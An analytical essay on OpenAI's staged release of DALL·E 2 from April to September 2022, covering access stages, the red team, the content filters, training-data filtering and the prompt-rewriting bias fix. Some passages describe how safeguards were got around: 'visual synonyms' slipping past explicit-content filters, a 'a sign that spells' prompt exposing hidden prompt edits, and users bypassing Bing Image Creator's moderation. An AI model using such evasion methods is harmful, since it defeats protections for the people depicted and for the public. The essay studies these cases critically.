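# OpenAI's staged release of DALL·E 2, April to September 2022

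## What was DALL·E 2, and how did access to it widen?

DALL·E 2 was an image generator from OpenAI, an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco. A user typed a description, such as "cats playing chess", and the system produced several pictures to match, many of which looked like photographs. OpenAI announced it on 6 April 2022 and at first let only about 400 people it had selected use it. The company then admitted more people in stages, began charging in July, and on 28 September opened the service to anyone who signed up.

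OpenAI presented the slow opening as a safety measure. Judging whether it worked means asking both whether going slowly reduced the harm done by DALL·E 2 and whether it made image generation as a whole any safer, when other groups were building similar systems and could release them however they liked.

### What the system did

DALL·E 2 was mainly used to turn text into pictures. In a demonstration for The New York Times' *Meet DALL-E, the A.I. That Draws Anything at Your Command* (2022), the OpenAI researcher Alex Nichol asked for "a teapot in the shape of an avocado" and got ten versions (the later paid service returned four per request). Nichol also erased the trumpet from a picture of a teddy bear and asked for a guitar, which appeared between the bear's arms. This function, which OpenAI called Edit, worked on uploaded pictures as well as generated ones. It made changes in seconds that,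 as Fortune (2022) pointed out, had previously required Photoshop or some skill in digital art. Another function, Variations, made new pictures resembling an existing one.

OpenAI had shown a first DALL·E in January 2021 without releasing it to the public. OpenAI's web page *DALL·E 2* reported that evaluators preferred the new system to the first 71.7% of the time for matching the caption and 88.8% for photorealism. The photorealism result matters more for misuse, since a fake photograph can deceive people in a way that a cartoon can't. DALL·E 2 still got many requests wrong. When Nichol asked it to put the Eiffel Tower on the moon, it put the moon in the sky above the tower.

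Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, described how it worked. The design rests on CLIP, an earlier OpenAI model that turns a picture or a sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that a picture and a fitting caption get similar lists. One part of DALL·E 2, the "prior", takes a caption and generates the embedding of an image that would suit it. Another part, the "decoder", turns that embedding into an actual image. The decoder is a diffusion model, which means that it starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step until a picture remains. If *y* is the caption, *z* the image embedding and *x* the image, then

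P(*x* | *y*) = P(*x* | *z*, *y*) · P(*z* | *y*),

so drawing an embedding from the prior and then an image from the decoder amounts to drawing an image for the caption. That first image is only 64 pixels on a side, and two more models enlarge it to 256 and then to 1,024. OpenAI trained the system on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet.

This design needs almost nothing extra to make variations of an existing picture. CLIP converts the picture into an embedding, and the decoder makes a new picture from it with fresh randomness. The new picture keeps whatever CLIP recorded, such as the clock in a painting or its surrealist style, and the decoder makes up the rest.

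### GPT-2, GPT-3 and the case for going slowly

OpenAI had already tried two other ways of holding a model back, both with systems that write text. It announced GPT-2 in February 2019, in *Better language models and their implications*, but withheld the full model, citing the danger of fake news articles, impersonation and spam. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. OpenAI first published a version with 124 million parameters, then released versions with 355 million in May and 774 million in August, and the full model in November.

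OpenAI called this staged release and defined it as "the gradual release of a family of models over time". It left time between releases so that it and outside partners could do research, and their findings informed the next decision. For instance, researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found GPT-2's text. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next-smaller model, and OpenAI gave that small difference as a reason for releasing the full model. It also reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

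GPT-2's staged release had two weaknesses. Each step was permanent, because nobody can recall a model that strangers have downloaded. Other groups could also build such a model, and by August 2019 OpenAI had spoken with more than five that had replicated GPT-2. The delay was therefore useful only as long as those groups also withheld their models.

GPT-3 was much more capable than its predecessor, and OpenAI kept it on its own computers. From June 2020, approved customers could use it through an API, an interface that lets one company's software send requests to another's. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for offering access this way: selling it would help pay for research, most organisations could not afford to run such large models themselves, and the company could respond to misuse by cutting off the customer responsible. The third is a safety argument, which OpenAI made alongside a commercial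 one.

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) turned the GPT-3 arrangement into a general proposal. A developer can share a model as information, by handing over the files, or as a tool, by letting people use it without giving them the files. Shevlane compared the second option to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. Structured access in this sense needs two kinds of control. "Use controls" govern who may use the system and for what. They may be procedural, like vetting applicants, or built into the software, like a block on certain outputs. "Modification and reproduction controls" stop users from altering or copying the model to bypass the use controls. A developer who keeps the model can also change the rules later or withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful.

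A developer can use staged release without structured access, or structured access without staged release. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, but at each stage anyone could download and alter the released model. With DALL·E 2, OpenAI combined the two approaches by keeping a single system on its servers and letting more people use it over time. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) defines staged release as release in steps over a set period, with the time between steps meant for monitoring and research on harms. This definition covers both GPT-2 and DALL·E 2.

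OpenAI explained why it wanted real users in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse*, published on 3 March 2022, about a month before DALL·E 2 appeared. Its main argument was that deployment had taught the company far more about safety and misuse than research alone could have. For example, OpenAI had prepared for political disinformation but then encountered spam for dubious medical products and people role-playing racist fantasies. It had also capped the length of GPT-3's output because it thought propagandists would want long articles, but a pilot study then showed that such caps had little effect on rule-breaking. OpenAI said its own practice was to analyse risks before launch, start with a small user base and apply the lessons before any larger launch, but that other developers need not all do the same.

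Those examples show that a developer guarding only against the misuse it imagined will guard against some of the wrong things, but they don't show how much harm the approach prevented. OpenAI wrote of stopping "hundreds of actors" but gave no rates, and was still exploring how to share statistics on safety incidents. If problems surface only in real use, that is as much a reason to release the system as to start small.

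OpenAI calls this approach iterative deployment. In a comment to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) defined it as "gradually putting increasingly capable AI into people's hands", partly so that society could adjust. In 2022 the company had emphasized a narrower benefit, learning from users how to improve the safeguards.

### From 400 users to three million

DALL·E 2 went from private testing to open sign-up in less than six months, compared with about seventeen for GPT-3. Joanne Jang, DALL·E 2's product manager, announced the first expansion of access in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022). OpenAI announced the later ones in *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022), *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) and *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022).

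| Date in 2022 | Who could use it | Terms | OpenAI's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 April: research preview | Up to 400 invited people | No commercial use; users asked not to share photorealistic images that include faces | To learn what the system could and could not do, and to build in safeguards |
| 18 May: wider preview | Up to 1,000 more people a week, from a waitlist | As before | Early users had helped improve the safety system; Jang hoped to go faster as confidence in it grew |
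| 20 July: paid beta | One million people on the waitlist, invited over several weeks | 50 free credits in the first month and 15 a month after that; 115 more for $15; commercial use allowed | OpenAI had improved its safeguards with lessons from the preview |
| 28 September: no waitlist | Anyone who signed up; over 1.5 million users, over 2 million images a day | As in the beta | Real-world use had let OpenAI strengthen its filters and its detection of misuse |
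| 3 November: developer access | All customers of OpenAI's API; over 3 million people already using DALL·E, over 4 million images a day | Developers may build DALL·E into their own products | OpenAI had built lessons from earlier users into filters that developers could rely on |

On OpenAI's website, the timeline at the foot of the September post now puts the preview in March and the beta in June, although the text above it puts the preview in April. An archived copy on gwern.net has the correct months. The timeline in OpenAI's August 2019 post on GPT-2 has a similar error, so the website is probably the source of the mistakes.

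In April OpenAI said the first group would include up to 400 people, but in September it described the group as "200 artists, researchers, and trusted users". The two figures are consistent if the September figure excludes staff. Analytics India Magazine's *Why is OpenAI slow in releasing its innovation to public* breaks the 400 down into 200 OpenAI employees, 165 "company friends", ten creatives and a few researchers, which leaves about 200 people without the employees. This explanation fits the figures best, though OpenAI does not seem to have stated it explicitly.

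During the preview, Mira Murati, OpenAI's head of research, told The New York Times, "This is not a product." By contrast, Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022) noted that OpenAI had let vetted companies use GPT-3 commercially while researchers were still testing it for bias.

Access widened in very uneven steps. Some time after the May announcement, a spokeswoman told Platformer, for *How DALL-E could power a creative revolution*, that users numbered "in the low thousands". At 1,000 a week, the nine weeks from 18 May to 20 July would have added about 9,000 people. OpenAI then invited a million, roughly a hundred times as many. Most of the opening happened over the summer, since the service already had more than 1.5 million users when the waitlist ended in September, though that step got more attention. Output grew just as abruptly. Users made 3 million images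 in the first six weeks of the preview, and by late September they were making more than that every two days.

Server capacity, as well as safety, set the pace of the release. Michigan Public's *Surreal or too real?*, an NPR report from the week of the July launch, reported that company officials worried too many simultaneous users would overwhelm the servers, and that they had limited the preview to 50 images a day for that reason. That limit is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own total of three million images from 400 people in six weeks, which is about 180 per person per day. Either the group had already grown or the limit counted requests rather than images. A company short of computing capacity would also have let people in slowly, so the timetable alone is weak evidence of caution.

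The beta changed the terms of use as well as the number of users. Each request used one credit and returned four images, or three for an edit or variation. Beyond the free allowance, a request cost about 13 cents, or a little over 3 cents an image. Users could now sell what they made, including images from the preview. But the free allowance shrank to 15 credits a month, enough for about 60 images. A preview user could have made that many in two days, even under the stricter reading of the old limit.

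When OpenAI dropped the waitlist in September, people could already use rival image generators. VentureBeat noted at the time that Midjourney had been in open beta since mid-July and that Stability AI had released Stable Diffusion in August.

In November, OpenAI gave developers access to DALL·E so they could build it into their own products. Microsoft was adding it to a design app called Designer and to its Bing search engine, and the photo company Mixtiles was using it to make wall art. In April, OpenAI had chosen its users one by one, which is about as strict as Shevlane's procedural controls get. Seven months later, many users would be other companies' customers, and OpenAI relied far more on its filters.

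## Why did OpenAI limit access in April 2022?

OpenAI gave its reasons in *DALL·E 2 Preview: Risks and Limitations*, a system card by Pamela Mishkin, Lama Ahmad and colleagues that it published along with DALL·E 2. A system card describes what an AI system can do, what might go wrong with it and what its developer has done about those risks. Mishkin, Ahmad and colleagues warned in the opening summary that without "sufficient guardrails" people could use such models to make many kinds of deceptive or harmful content.

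OpenAI's reasoning was roughly that filters would stop some harmful images, but people would have to check images too. A filter on requests checks only the words a user types or the picture a user uploads, while much of the harm depends on how the finished image looks and what somebody does with it. People can check only so many images, so OpenAI had to keep the number of users small, and because the safeguards were new, it wanted users it could trust. It would use what it learned from them to improve the safeguards and then let in more people. It is doubtful, though, whether lessons from trusted users would apply to everyone else.

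### The red team

Vox reported that in February 2022 OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to form a red team, a group that looks for a system's faults and possible misuses before wider release. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) write in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* that the company has used outside red teams for major releases since DALL·E 2. They call its earlier risk assessments for GPT-3 and for Codex, a model that writes computer code, preliminary. They think outside testers are especially useful when a system is too new to have a reliable benchmark, and give DALL·E 2's function for changing part of a picture as one example.

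The testers' best-documented finding was that "visual synonyms", harmless words for things that look like forbidden things, got past the filters meant to block sexually explicit images. Ahmad and colleagues write that OpenAI then strengthened these defences before it deployed the system. But the newsletter Year 2049, which summarised the risk document shortly after the launch, reported that visual synonyms could still produce images suggesting violence or nudity.

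A red team's findings depend on which version of a model it tests. Testing without filters shows what the technology can do, and testing with filters shows what gets past them. Neither fully shows how bans, monitoring and enforcement work with real users. Ahmad and colleagues note that only testing after deployment covers all of this, but its results come after users have the system. A preview for a few hundred people was a compromise that let OpenAI watch its safeguards in real use while few people could do damage.

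According to Vox, one of the red team's main recommendations was to limit the first release to trusted users, and OpenAI agreed. The company had already been having second thoughts about selling access to GPT-3 while still testing it for bias. Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI, told Vox in 2021 that sales and testing had so far gone on in parallel and "maybe that should change for future models". With DALL·E 2, OpenAI delayed commercial use.

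The 23-person red team had less than ten weeks between the start of February and the launch on 6 April. That was enough time to find categories of problems, but not to work out how often each would occur when the public used DALL·E 2.

### The risks OpenAI named

The document grouped the risks under six headings, which Year 2049 lists as explicit content; bias and representation; harassment, bullying and exploitation; disinformation and misinformation; economic effects; and copyright and trademarks. Limiting access to a small group of trusted users reduces some of these risks far more than others.

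Explicit content was the most obvious risk. OpenAI had removed the most explicit pictures from the training data, and its filters blocked requests for violent or sexual images, but harmless wording could still produce suggestive ones. A filter also has to apply one standard to everyone, and OpenAI acknowledged that whether something is explicit depends on context and that people disagree about, for instance, what counts as hate speech.

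DALL·E 2 could produce biased images even when the user was neither malicious nor careless. If a request left out a person's sex or race, the model filled it in from patterns in its training data. In OpenAI's sample images, "lawyer" gave mostly white men and "flight attendant" gave women. Year 2049 adds that nurses were mostly women and chief executives mostly men, that white people appeared too often in general, and that weddings, restaurants and homes looked Western unless the user asked for something else. Fixing one problem could make another worse. When OpenAI filtered sexual images out of the training data, the model drew fewer women.

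When Vox asked about these results, Miles Brundage, OpenAI's head of policy research, said that nobody in the industry had a foolproof answer and that much of the current work was "being transparent and upfront with users" about the problems that remained. Helen Ngo, a researcher affiliated with Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, told Vox that the field also had no agreed way to measure bias. OpenAI could therefore show convincing examples of bias, but it had no accepted threshold for deciding when the system was fair enough to release.

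The risk of harassment came largely from the editing function. DALL·E 2 matched the textures, shadows and reflections of the original photograph, so a viewer might not notice the change. Editing this way also took less skill and time than using Photoshop, so more people could fake a photograph to humiliate an acquaintance.

Disinformation raises a similar concern on a larger scale. OpenAI also warned that such models could affect "how people perceive the authenticity of content more generally". People who know that a computer can produce a convincing photograph of anything have a reason to doubt real ones. Restricting access to 400 people does little to prevent this, because the doubt comes from knowing that the technology exists, and OpenAI was publicising it.

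DALL·E 2 posed an economic risk because it could take over some of the work of designers, photographers, models and artists. OpenAI also warned that the system could reproduce trademarked logos and copyrighted characters, which were hard to filter out of such a large training set. The ban on commercial use limited both problems during the preview, but it also meant that OpenAI would learn little about either, since nobody could legitimately replace a paid illustrator with DALL·E 2 until the ban ended.

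### The safeguards and their gaps

Besides choosing its users, OpenAI used software to check each text prompt and uploaded image and refuse those that seemed to break the rules. It also had "automated and human monitoring systems" to look for misuse, and it limited how many images each person could make. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), a paper on how companies' design choices affect the misuse of image and video generators, adds that users had to verify an email address and state what they intended to do, and that OpenAI could suspend suspicious accounts.

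Other protections, like the preview's rules on selling images and sharing realistic faces, depended on users' cooperation. The content policy banned violent, adult and political images, among others. Each image had a signature, a row of small coloured squares in the bottom right corner, by which viewers could identify its source unless someone had cropped it off.

*Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* (Grimm, 2026), a study of online moderation based partly on the author's own experience, reproduces the content policy as of 20 July, the day the paid beta began. By then the policy banned eleven categories of content and limited users to "G-rated" images, the American film rating for all ages. The political category covered politicians, ballot boxes and protests, and the health category people who were ill. Users had to disclose that an image was AI-generated whenever they shared it, even in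 private. Grimm thinks bans this broad protected OpenAI's reputation more than the public. The two motives are hard to tell apart from outside, since a fake photograph of a politician would have hurt both the company's reputation and the public.

None of these filters could be enough, even with better engineering. A prompt filter checks only words, and innocent words can describe a picture that looks like something objectionable. Better software can reduce this problem, for example by also checking the finished image. But some harmful images contain nothing objectionable. OpenAI gave the example of a picture of happy people on a park bench, shared as part of a disinformation campaign to contradict reports of a military operation in that park. No filter could stop that picture without also refusing ordinary requests for people in parks. The harm comes from the caption somebody adds later,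 on a website OpenAI doesn't control.

Later evidence shows that the filters were imperfect, but not that they were useless. *Video Deepfake Abuse* notes that researchers got DALL·E 2 to produce some sexual or otherwise unsuitable content. It also reports no known evidence that anyone successfully used the system at scale to make fake intimate images of particular people.

### The 400 users

OpenAI had people review the images to make up for the gaps in the software. Analytics India Magazine, quoting from the risk document, reports that the company capped the preview at 400 users to keep the number of images low enough for human review and for studying possible misuse.

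The numbers support this reasoning. Early users made about 71,000 images a day. If a reviewer spent five seconds on each, checking them all would take about 100 hours a day, the work of a dozen full-time staff. By late September, users were making two million images a day, which would take nearly 350 people to check. A small team could review every image at the earlier volume, but at the later one a company would have to rely on software to choose which images anyone saw. The July terms of use that Grimm reproduces are consistent with this. Under them, a person, possibly an outside contractor, might review a user's prompts and uploads if, for example, an image was "flagged as sensitive".

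The cap explains why there were only 400 users, but not why OpenAI chose these ones. More than 90% of the places went to people who worked for OpenAI or had some personal or business connection to it. They were 200 employees and 165 "company friends", who included board members, a few Microsoft employees and some friends and relatives of staff. Only about 25 places were left for researchers. Vox described the group as employees and board members "plus hand-picked academics and creatives", which is correct but makes the outsiders sound more numerous than they were.

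According to Analytics India Magazine, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not granted access in an inclusive way, and that this could benefit some groups over others. People close to the company got months of practice with a tool that might change their trade, while other illustrators could only look at the results. OpenAI still judged limited access "overall right" as a starting point, because it would show the risks as clearly as possible. It also promised researchers longer-term access to the underlying model through a separate programme.

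OpenAI also acknowledged, in a passage quoted by Vox, that even if the preview did no direct harm, showing what the technology could do "could motivate various actors to increase their investment in related technologies and tactics". Limiting the number of users didn't address this, because competitors could see that the method worked from the sample images and technical paper OpenAI had published. OpenAI could have avoided the effect only by keeping quiet about DALL·E 2, but Brundage told Vox that some of its researchers were keen to get it out because they saw others catching up.

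### Could 400 insiders stand in for the public?

A small group can reveal a lot about unintended harm. An employee who asks for a picture of a lawyer can notice as easily as a stranger that the results are all men. In July OpenAI reported that early users had flagged sensitive and biased images, and that these reports had helped it design and evaluate a change to the system. The group's narrowness still matters, because people notice some stereotypes more readily than others. Ahmad and colleagues recommend considering profession, education, age, location and language when choosing a red team, and the friends and families of one company's staff are unlikely to vary much on several of these.

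The early users' behavior could reveal little about deliberate misuse. OpenAI picked people it did not expect to harass anyone or spread propaganda, and an employee who did so would risk losing their job. Good behavior by this group would mostly show that OpenAI had chosen its users well.

Even 400 people drawn at random from the public would have been too few. Suppose that one user in a thousand intends serious misuse. The chance that a random group of 400 contains no such person is

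0.999⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.67,

so two times out of three the preview would have turned up nobody of this kind. Among the 1.5 million users DALL·E had by September, there would have been about 1,500. Put the other way round, finding no bad actors in a random sample of 400 rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above roughly 0.75%, which is still more than 11,000 people in 1.5 million. The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, made the point without the arithmetic during the preview: it is difficult to predict what happens when hundreds of thousands of people make tens of millions of images.

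The red team was supposed to fill this gap by thinking like attackers. It found the weakness in the filters, which ordinary use might have taken much longer to expose. But testers can only try the misuse they think of, and the medical spam that surprised OpenAI with GPT-3 suggests they miss a lot. The public also finds misuses that are hard to plan for. In 2023 users of a Microsoft tool built on a later version of DALL·E got past its moderation to make pictures of cartoon characters carrying out the 11 September attacks, according to the OECD's *Bing Image Creator Used to Generate Offensive 9/11-Themed Content Featuring Cartoon Characters* (2023).

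A chosen group of users may also fail to show where the rules are too strict. Grimm got access in late July and first asked for a crucified pope in the style of the painter Francis Bacon, who was known for both popes and crucifixions. DALL·E 2 refused, and a notice warned that further violations could lead to suspension, without naming the rule involved. This is one user's experience, and OpenAI may have known about such refusals and accepted them. Still, it happened on an outsider's first request, after more than three months of preview.

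The preview was therefore much better at containing harm than at forecasting it. If the filters failed, a few hundred people with little wish to misuse DALL·E 2 would do limited damage, and OpenAI could see what had gone wrong. That is a good reason to start small even if the group's behavior reveals nothing about the public's. Brundage gave Vox a different argument, that developers can't predict everything and that it is "valuable to get in contact with reality". But a preview made up mostly of colleagues and friends offers only a little of that contact. Vox's reporter doubted that such contact justified a launch when so many of the problems were already known.

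OpenAI already expected to release DALL·E 2 when the preview began. At the launch, The Next Web reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive, hoped to have a product out that summer, once researchers had investigated the risks. The early users could influence how OpenAI released the model, and perhaps delay its release.

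## What did OpenAI learn before it ended the waitlist?

Between May and September 2022, OpenAI published several accounts of what it had learned about DALL·E 2's risks, both from people using the system and from laboratory experiments that preceded the preview. It documented the experiments much better, explaining its methods and giving results from before and after its fixes. For most of the lessons from users, it gave one number or none.

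### The May figures

On 18 May, six weeks into the preview, Jang reported that users had made over 3 million images. Less than 0.05% of the images they had downloaded or shared publicly had been flagged as possible content policy violations, and human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those flags.

Jang did not give the number of downloaded or shared images, so the percentages yield only upper limits. If users had downloaded or shared all 3 million, there would have been fewer than

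3,000,000 × 0.0005 = 1,500

flagged images, and about 450 of those would have been confirmed violations. The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 is pretty compliant* treated 450 as the actual count. The true count was probably well below that, because people keep only some of what an image generator gives them. Jang also wrote that the confirmed violations had led to "an account deactivation". OpenAI had announced places for only 400 people by then, so it is unlikely to have closed 450 accounts. Either there were far fewer violations or a few people committed most of them.

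The rate excludes prompts that the filters blocked, so it doesn't measure how often people tried to make something forbidden. It also excludes images that users neither downloaded nor shared and, most importantly, violations that nobody flagged. Reviewers confirmed 30% of flags, so about seven in ten were false alarms, but there is no figure for harmful images that went unnoticed. OpenAI could have estimated that number by having reviewers check a random sample of unflagged images. It may well have done so, since it had kept the preview small partly to let people review images, but it published no result.

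Even if the public behaved as well as these hand-picked users, there would be many more violations in total. By September, users were making two million images a day, and the same maximum rate would mean up to 300 confirmed violations a day.

Jang wrote that OpenAI had improved its text filters and tuned its automated detection of violations during these weeks, but she did not describe the changes or say how much they helped.

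### Filtering the training data

In June 2022, OpenAI published *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, a post by Alex Nichol about the model's training images. OpenAI had removed violent and sexual pictures from the training data so that the model would be worse at generating them.

OpenAI trained classifiers, programs that sort images into categories, to find these pictures among hundreds of millions. It started with a few hundred examples for each category, then had people label images that the classifier was likely to get wrong. These included images the classifier had marked as violent or sexual, many of them harmless, and images similar to known violent or sexual ones that it tended to miss. OpenAI set the final classifiers to remove too much rather than too little, because teaching a model something new later is easier than making it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset,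 mostly images that did not break the content policy.

OpenAI tested the filters on GLIDE, an earlier OpenAI image generator. It trained one copy on all the images and another on the filtered set, with the same settings. The filtered copy produced less explicit content, as intended, but also fewer images of women. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered copy produced more images of men than women, and the filtered copy produced almost only men. OpenAI suspected that the original dataset showed women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers might be biased. It then counted words in the captions and found that filtering had cut the frequency of "woman" by 14% and "man" by 6%.

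OpenAI compensated by giving more weight in training to the kinds of images that the filters had disproportionately removed. Its post gives the example of a dataset that is half cats and half dogs. If a filter removes 75% of the dogs and 50% of the cats, the remaining images are two-thirds cats and one-third dogs. Counting each dog twice restores the balance.

For real images, nobody has to list the categories by hand. OpenAI took equal numbers of images from the filtered and unfiltered datasets and trained another classifier to guess which dataset each had come from. The weight of an image *x* is then

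*w*(*x*) = P(unfiltered | *x*) / P(filtered | *x*).

In the example, dogs make up 1/2 of the unfiltered set and 1/3 of the filtered set. A dog picture therefore comes from the unfiltered set with probability (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.6, and its weight is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The same calculation gives a cat picture a weight of 0.75. A dog picture thus counts twice as much as a cat picture, which makes up for the filtered set having half as many dogs as cats.

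OpenAI used a weak classifier for this step so that it would pick up only broad patterns, such as pictures of women becoming rarer. A perfect classifier would learn the filter's exact rule and give every image that passed the filter the same weight, which would correct nothing.

After reweighting, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were both within 1% of their original values. The post swaps the two words in reporting these results, so it is unclear which ended slightly high and which slightly low. The correction undid only the bias that filtering had added. The unfiltered model had also drawn mostly male chief executives, and OpenAI did not try to fix that here.

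The same post reported that earlier internal models had sometimes reproduced training images exactly, which raised copyright and privacy problems. OpenAI generated images for 50,000 captions from the training data and found a few hundred copies. Nearly all were simple graphics with many near-duplicates in the dataset, such as a clock face that appeared repeatedly with different times.

OpenAI grouped similar images into clusters and looked for duplicates within each cluster, because comparing every image with every other would have taken too long. In a trial on part of the data, one round of clustering found 85% of duplicate pairs, and five different rounds together found 97%. Removing the duplicates shrank the dataset by almost a quarter. When OpenAI repeated the test with a model trained on the smaller dataset, it found no copies, and human evaluators slightly preferred the new model's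 pictures.

OpenAI filtered explicit images out of the training data before it trained DALL·E 2. The April risk document had already mentioned the filtering and its effect on images of women, so OpenAI did not need the preview to learn about either. Yet when it opened the paid beta on 20 July, OpenAI listed the removal of explicit training images among safety steps "based on learnings from the research preview". The wording may just be careless, since the same list includes changes that OpenAI did make during the preview.

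### The July change to pictures of people

On 18 July, in *Reducing Bias and Improving Safety in DALL·E 2* (2022), OpenAI announced a "new technique" for prompts that described a person without giving race or gender, such as "firefighter". In an internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds with the technique than without it.

This result is hard to interpret without the starting rate. A twelvefold increase could be from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%. One can infer only that users had previously seen diversity no more than about 8% of the time, since twelve times any higher rate would exceed 100%. OpenAI did not publish the number of users or the prompts they judged. It also measured whether people noticed variety, not whether, say, women appeared as often among the lawyers as among the flight attendants.

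The April risk document had already described the bias, so the early users whose reports helped shape this change supplied at most more examples of it and a way to judge the fix.

OpenAI did not explain the technique, but outsiders quickly worked it out. *A Sign That Spells* (Offert and Phan, 2022) describes a test that the Twitter user Andy Baio posted on the day of the announcement. Baio gave DALL·E 2 the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells", so that any word OpenAI secretly added to the end would appear on the sign. He got pictures of people holding signs with words like "woman", "black" and "Asian". New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female' to some image prompts* (2022) reported similar results from Richard Zhang of Adobe Research, including a picture of a Black woman whose sign read "BLACK".

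An OpenAI spokesperson then told New Scientist that the company did modify such prompts, specifying race and gender "with weights based on the world's population". OpenAI refused to give the magazine access to run its own tests.

The model was therefore as biased as before, and OpenAI had changed only the requests that reached it. Offert and Phan wrote that the company had fixed "not the model but the user". In The Daily Beast's *Image Generators Like DALL-E Are Mimicking Our Worst Biases*, Casey Fiesler, who studies AI ethics at the University of Colorado Boulder, called the change a band-aid. She also thought it was better than nothing because people see only the output. That seems right for someone who wants a picture of a chief executive, but the objection that the model itself was still biased has more force where people use it without the words OpenAI added.

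That may have happened within months. The Daily Beast reported that the prompt "CEO" had produced almost only white men before July and a much more varied set of people afterwards. But *Stable Bias* (Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) found that DALL·E 2 produced white men 97% of the time for prompts such as "CEO" or "director", according to MIT Technology Review, as quoted by jboy in *See how biased AI image models are*.

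Luccioni and colleagues generated portraits for 146 professions with DALL·E 2 and two versions of Stable Diffusion. They did not want to assign a gender or race to invented people, so they made reference images from prompts such as "Photo portrait of a Black woman at work" and sorted these into 24 clusters of similar images. They then counted how many of the profession portraits fell into each cluster. The table shows the share that fell into clusters associated with the word "woman", with professions grouped into fifths by how many of their US workers are women.

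| Group of professions | Women among US workers | DALL·E 2 images | Stable Diffusion 1.4 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest women | 7.5% | 1.4% | 8.5% |
| Second fifth | 26.5% | 2.8% | 15.2% |
| Middle fifth | 47.1% | 6.0% | 32.2% |
| Fourth fifth | 68.4% | 21.6% | 54.3% |
| Most women | 86.8% | 56.3% | 83.0% |

DALL·E 2 was the least diverse of the three systems. In professions where nearly half the workers are women, only 6% of its portraits fell into clusters associated with women.

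These results are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account of its technique. If OpenAI had been adding genders in proportion to the world's population, about half the requests would have specified a woman. Either OpenAI was not applying the technique to these requests, or the added words had little effect. Luccioni and colleagues used DALL·E 2 through its API and warned that they could not tell whether OpenAI was altering their prompts.

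Adding words to a prompt usually changes who appears in the images. In *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, Naik and Nushi (2023) found almost no women among DALL·E 2's images of chief executives and no Black workers in 72% of the occupations they tested. But when they specified a gender, only 5% of the images showed the opposite one. Specifying race was less reliable, and "black mail carrier" produced white people. The technique therefore seems more likely to have been off than to have failed. If so, people using products that developers had built on DALL·E 2 may not have benefited from it.

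OpenAI kept the approach for DALL·E 3 in 2023, with ChatGPT rewriting users' prompts to describe people in more varied ways. The rewriting sometimes went too far. In an example from OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), it added a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman to a request for tiny potato kings. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) found that DALL·E 3 favoured women for chief executives, pilots and scientists, while the three other models drew mostly men.

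### The rules on faces

OpenAI changed its rules on faces more than once during the preview. In April it asked users not to share realistic images that included faces, and its software blocked only political figures. In May Jang wrote that OpenAI believed the request had been "effective in limiting potential harm" and would keep it, but gave no evidence of its effect.

OpenAI dropped the request about a month later. Vice reported on an email telling testers that they could now share realistic faces of people who did not exist. The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 may now generate faces* (2022) quotes a user's tweet that dates the change to 21 June. OpenAI's stated reason was that DALL·E 2 now rejected attempts to depict any public figure, including celebrities, and no longer accepted uploaded photographs of faces. These safeguards addressed the risk of impersonation, though The Decoder pointed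 out that a fake photograph of children in a war zone can mislead people even if nobody recognises the children.

OpenAI kept both blocks when the paid beta opened in July. It said it had used "advanced techniques", which it did not explain, to stop the model from producing realistic faces of real people.

On 19 September OpenAI lifted the block on uploaded faces. Nono.MA's *Editing photos with faces on DALL·E is back* (2022) and Gizmodo (2022) both quote from the email to users, so the reports are reliable. The Decoder's *DALL-E 2 now lets you upload and edit faces* confirms that testers had been able to use the function before OpenAI withdrew it. Its claim that DALL·E 2 had been barred from generating faces until a few days earlier is wrong, because OpenAI had allowed this in June.

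OpenAI gave users' wishes as a reason. People missed being able to try out hairstyles and edit the backgrounds of family photos, filmmakers wanted to edit scenes with people in them, and a reconstructive surgeon had used DALL·E to show patients possible results. These examples showed OpenAI what the tool was good for, which it could hardly have learned without users. On safety, OpenAI said in the email only that it had improved its filters and built new ways to detect and respond to misuse.

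Users still needed the consent of anyone in a photograph they uploaded. Although a filter can block requests that name a celebrity, it cannot detect whether a classmate or former partner has agreed to appear. Protecting private individuals therefore depended mostly on users' honesty and on OpenAI catching abuse afterwards. The April risk document had warned of harassment through edited photographs. OpenAI restored the ability to edit uploaded photographs of people only nine days before opening sign-ups to everyone, which left very little time to learn how people would use it.

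### The September announcement

When OpenAI ended the waitlist, it wrote that learning from real-world use had let it improve its safety systems, "making wider availability possible today". It said it had made its filters "more robust at rejecting attempts to generate sexual, violent and other content" that broke its rules, and had built "new detection and response techniques to stop misuse". OpenAI had made nearly the same claims nine days earlier in its email about faces.

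OpenAI gave figures for users, daily images and members of its Discord community, but none for safety. It did not publish how many harmful requests the filters missed or how many harmless ones they refused, before or after the improvements. It also did not update the May figures, report how many accounts it had suspended, or name a threshold that DALL·E 2 had to meet before opening to everyone. OpenAI had far more data by September than in May, and the filters may have improved a great deal, but nobody outside the company could check whether they had.

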